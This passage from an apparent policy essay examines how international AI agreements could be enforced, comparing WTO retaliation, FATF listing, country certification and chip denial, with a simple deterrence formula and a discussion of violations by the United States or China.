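Independent bodies can authorise or recommend a penalty, but states nearly always have to carry it out. The main exception is a fine on a company, which the European Commission can impose under the AI Act. An international body could do the same only if national courts agreed to collect the money.

| Penalty | Who imposes it | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Trade retaliation | The state that won the case | The winner's market is too small to matter |
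| Listing a country as high-risk | An intergovernmental body, with banks and companies adding their own checks | Members do not agree to list a powerful state |
| Fine on a company | A regulator with authority over the company's market | The fine costs less than the violation earned |
| Denial of chips or markets | The states that control them | One important supplier or market keeps trading |

Under WTO rules, the winner of a case can raise tariffs on the loser's goods if the loser does not comply. This worked for the EU in a dispute over an American tax break for exporters. The WTO authorised tariffs on about $4 billion of American trade a year, the EU began to impose them in March 2004, and Congress repealed the tax break that October. Antigua had much less success after it won a case about American restrictions on online gambling. It obtained the right to suspend $21 million a year in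 obligations to the United States, including on copyright, but years later it had still not used that right. Retaliation also does not compensate for past harm, so a government can break the rules for several years and face retaliation only if it continues. Such a penalty would not deter a training run that lasts a month, because the run would be over before retaliation could begin.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) relies on publicity. The G7 created it in 1989 to fight money laundering, without a treaty, and its members decide by consensus. Its reviewers examine a country's laws and whether the authorities apply them. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a "grey" list, and the worst go on a "black" one. Grey-listing doesn't require anyone to stop trading with a country, but it makes banks more careful. Two IMF economists, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimated in 2021 that it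 reduced a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. Pakistan, which was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022, completed 34 required reforms to get off it.

FATF is fully intergovernmental and has no binding powers, but it still changes what states do because private banks, out of self-interest, punish the countries it lists. An AI list would need similarly cautious companies to enforce it. Cloud providers, insurers and chip sellers might do so if they risked prosecution or lawsuits for helping an illegal training run. Otherwise, listing a country would do little more than embarrass it.

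### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) builds on FATF and the UN agencies for aviation and shipping to propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. The organization would set minimum standards, and its auditors would check whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. National regulators would deal with the companies, so that international staff would not learn leading laboratories' secrets.

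Under one version of the standards, each country would have to license three things:

- training runs above a threshold such as 10^24 operations, and the release of the resulting models;
- companies that train models with more than a certain amount of computing power;
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which could not serve unlicensed companies.

A small country without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but the country would still impose the legal penalties itself.

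The international penalty is loss of trade. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting chips to them. Similarly, the United States can already ban a country's airlines if its aviation safety authority falls below international standards. Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties with trade or financial penalties were the most likely to achieve their aims.

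Trager and colleagues' cleverest idea is to make enforcement a condition of certification. Normally, each government hopes that others will bear the cost of punishing a violator. Under this rule, a country that kept trading with the violator would risk its own certificate, so governments would have to coordinate to avoid enforcing the rules. But if a large market left, other countries might prefer to keep trading with it and give up their certificates. Trager and colleagues accept that the departure of a few key markets could start a cascade of such departures.

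Customs officers would also have trouble applying the import ban, because they can't tell by looking at a car whether its designers used an uncertified model, whereas they can see which country a plane comes from. The ban would work better for AI services and for products whose makers must document their software. It would also miss military projects, which Trager, Kreps and Harack exclude from *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* because they expect military AI to need separate rules.

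The proposal does not specify who would decide to withdraw a certificate. If governments voted on it, they would protect their allies. It would be safer to let certificates expire every two years unless the auditors renewed them, so that a country's allies would have to act openly to preserve its certificate.

### Withholding the chips

Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would monitor companies and data centres directly. It would grow out of the existing network of national AI safety institutes. The institutes would first test models together, then turn their shared methods into international safeguards. Later, the agency would check whether companies followed those safeguards, at first using published documents and remote signals and eventually through inspections. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency, it would also be responsible for spreading the technology's benefits,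 which would give countries without frontier developers a reason to join.

The agency would have no penalties of its own. The Secure Chips Agreement would supply them by denying large quantities of the most advanced chips to countries that the agency had not found compliant. A country could regain access by correcting the problem. Belfield would build the system up in four stages:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and a registry tracks its owner. Reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
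2. Each sale is documented, so that the last recorded owner is responsible if a chip disappears. Auditors check a random sample.
3. New chips include security features, such as location checks, limits on how many can work together, or a processor that needs regular permission to keep running.
4. Members withhold chips from countries outside the agency's safeguards.

The agreement would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips. Its strength is that advanced chips are hard to stockpile, because newer ones soon outperform them. If other countries' computing capacity doubled every year, a country that received no new chips for two years would fall from parity to a quarter of its rivals' capacity. But it could still use the chips it had, so withholding new ones would not stop a training run already under way.

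Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and domestic chip production, and that countries such as the United Arab Emirates might resent a system that allows only some states to have the technology. He also expects the agency to consist mainly of American allies, without China. Existing export controls make China's absence less provocative than it sounds, since China would gain a route to chips it cannot buy now. Even so, an agency without China could not inspect the second most important host of frontier developers.

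The two proposals complement each other fairly well. Certification pressures countries that want to sell AI products, and chip controls pressure those that want to build models. A country that does both has more to lose, but both penalties depend on the United States taking part.

### When cheating pays

A government or company that weighs costs and benefits will be deterred if

*p* × *q* × *L* ≥ *G*

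where *p* is the probability of detection, *q* the probability that nobody blocks the punishment, *L* the loss it would cause, and *G* the gain from cheating. With a gain of 10, a detection probability of 0.8 and a penalty of 20, the expected penalty is 16 if nobody can block it, and cheating does not pay. If someone blocks the punishment half the time, the expected penalty falls to 8, and cheating pays.

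In this example, punishment has to go ahead at least 62.5% of the time. If it goes ahead only half the time, even perfect detection would barely deter, because the expected penalty would be exactly 10. Better sensors therefore cannot make up for a council in which the violator's allies usually block punishment. The alternative is to raise the penalty to 25, but the states that impose it also lose trade, and they may become more reluctant to punish as the penalty grows.

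The formula also applies to the four steps separately. If evidence, inspection, finding and penalty each succeed 85% of the time, all four succeed about 52% of the time, and the expected penalty is 10.4. At 80% each, it drops to 8.2. An AI body could do fairly well at every step and still not deter anyone. A drafter who can improve only one step should therefore choose the weakest, which in most of the institutions above is either the request for an inspection or the penalty.

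If an important market leaves, the effect is the same as that of a veto. If the United States accounts for half of the lost trade and stays out, the penalty falls from 20 to 10. At a detection probability of 0.8, the expected penalty is again 8.

The calculation so far assumes that the violator keeps its gain even after being caught. If inspectors discover a training run early and the host state stops it, the company gains only when the run goes undetected. Its expected gain falls from 10 to 2, so even the weakened expected penalty of 8 is more than enough to deter it. Fast enforcement can therefore substitute for severe penalties, provided the host government is not itself the violator.

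The calculation depends on what the violator believes. A government that puts the chance of detection at 0.4 expects a penalty of 8 at most, even if the true chance is 0.8. The inspectorate should publish some of its successes and let states try to hide test runs from it, so that they learn how hard hiding one is.

### When the violator is the United States or China

The ordinary procedure can work if a company in California or Hangzhou breaks the limit without its government's knowledge. The government has reasons to punish a company that deceived it, and its police can stop the run. The charter should therefore require every host state to make serious violations a crime and to protect employees who report them. Violations that a government orders or tolerates are much harder to deal with.

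The United States and China have both ignored international rulings. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had acted illegally by supporting rebels in Nicaragua, and the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In 2016 a tribunal ruled against China's claims in the South China Sea, and China declared the ruling void.

The treatment of Russia suggests how far other organisations will go against a large state. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist it, although Ukraine had asked it to. The same year, the OPCW's members declined to re-elect Russia to the Executive Council. Both organisations withdrew privileges they controlled, but neither cut Russia off from anything it badly needed.

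Denying chips is also less effective against the United States and China. The United States designs most of the best chips, and China is already under American restrictions, so there is less left to threaten it with. Offering to relax those restrictions in return for compliance might influence China more than a further penalty. The MIRI draft lists sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, the disruption of dangerous projects. Sabotaging a data centre may be feasible in a small country but could start a war if the target is a nuclear power.

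This leaves the other superpower as the main enforcer. If the United States cheated, China could stop observing the limit too, and nobody could veto that response. Suppose the United States would lose 15 from a resumed race. If the chance of detection is 0.8, its expected loss is 12, more than the 10 it would gain by cheating. The threat is credible because China would have little reason to hold back alone, but carrying it out would end the agreement and endanger every other country.

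Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, offers one example of successful enforcement and one of failure. In 1983, American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty on missile defences. The Soviet Union denied the violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and took the radar down, after the United States had made this a condition for further agreements. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the treaty on intermediate-range weapons. Russia denied it, and the treaty ended in 2019. In the Krasnoyarsk case, the Soviet government wanted further agreements with the United States, and the radar gave it no decisive advantage in the meantime.

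A secret training run might give such an advantage within weeks, so the charter should try to limit what a superpower could gain before anyone notices. Keeping nearly all advanced chips in monitored data centres would limit this gain more than a heavier penalty would. An expected penalty of 16 will not stop a government that values the lead at 100, but a secret run on a few hundred unmonitored chips is unlikely to produce a lead worth that much.

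The charter could also provide a response that stops short of ending the agreement. A host state found in violation might have to switch off as many chips as it had used illegally, for twice as long, under the supervision of the other host's inspectors. After a 20-day run on 50,000 chips, they would stand idle for 40 days. At $2 an hour for each chip, this would cost about $96 million. That is trivial for a superpower, but the lost computing time would cancel some of the lead gained from the violation. If the violator refused, the other host could suspend its own obligations for the same period. Independent inspectors would make this response safer by determining the size of the violation. Without them, each government would rely on its own estimate and might retaliate out of proportion.
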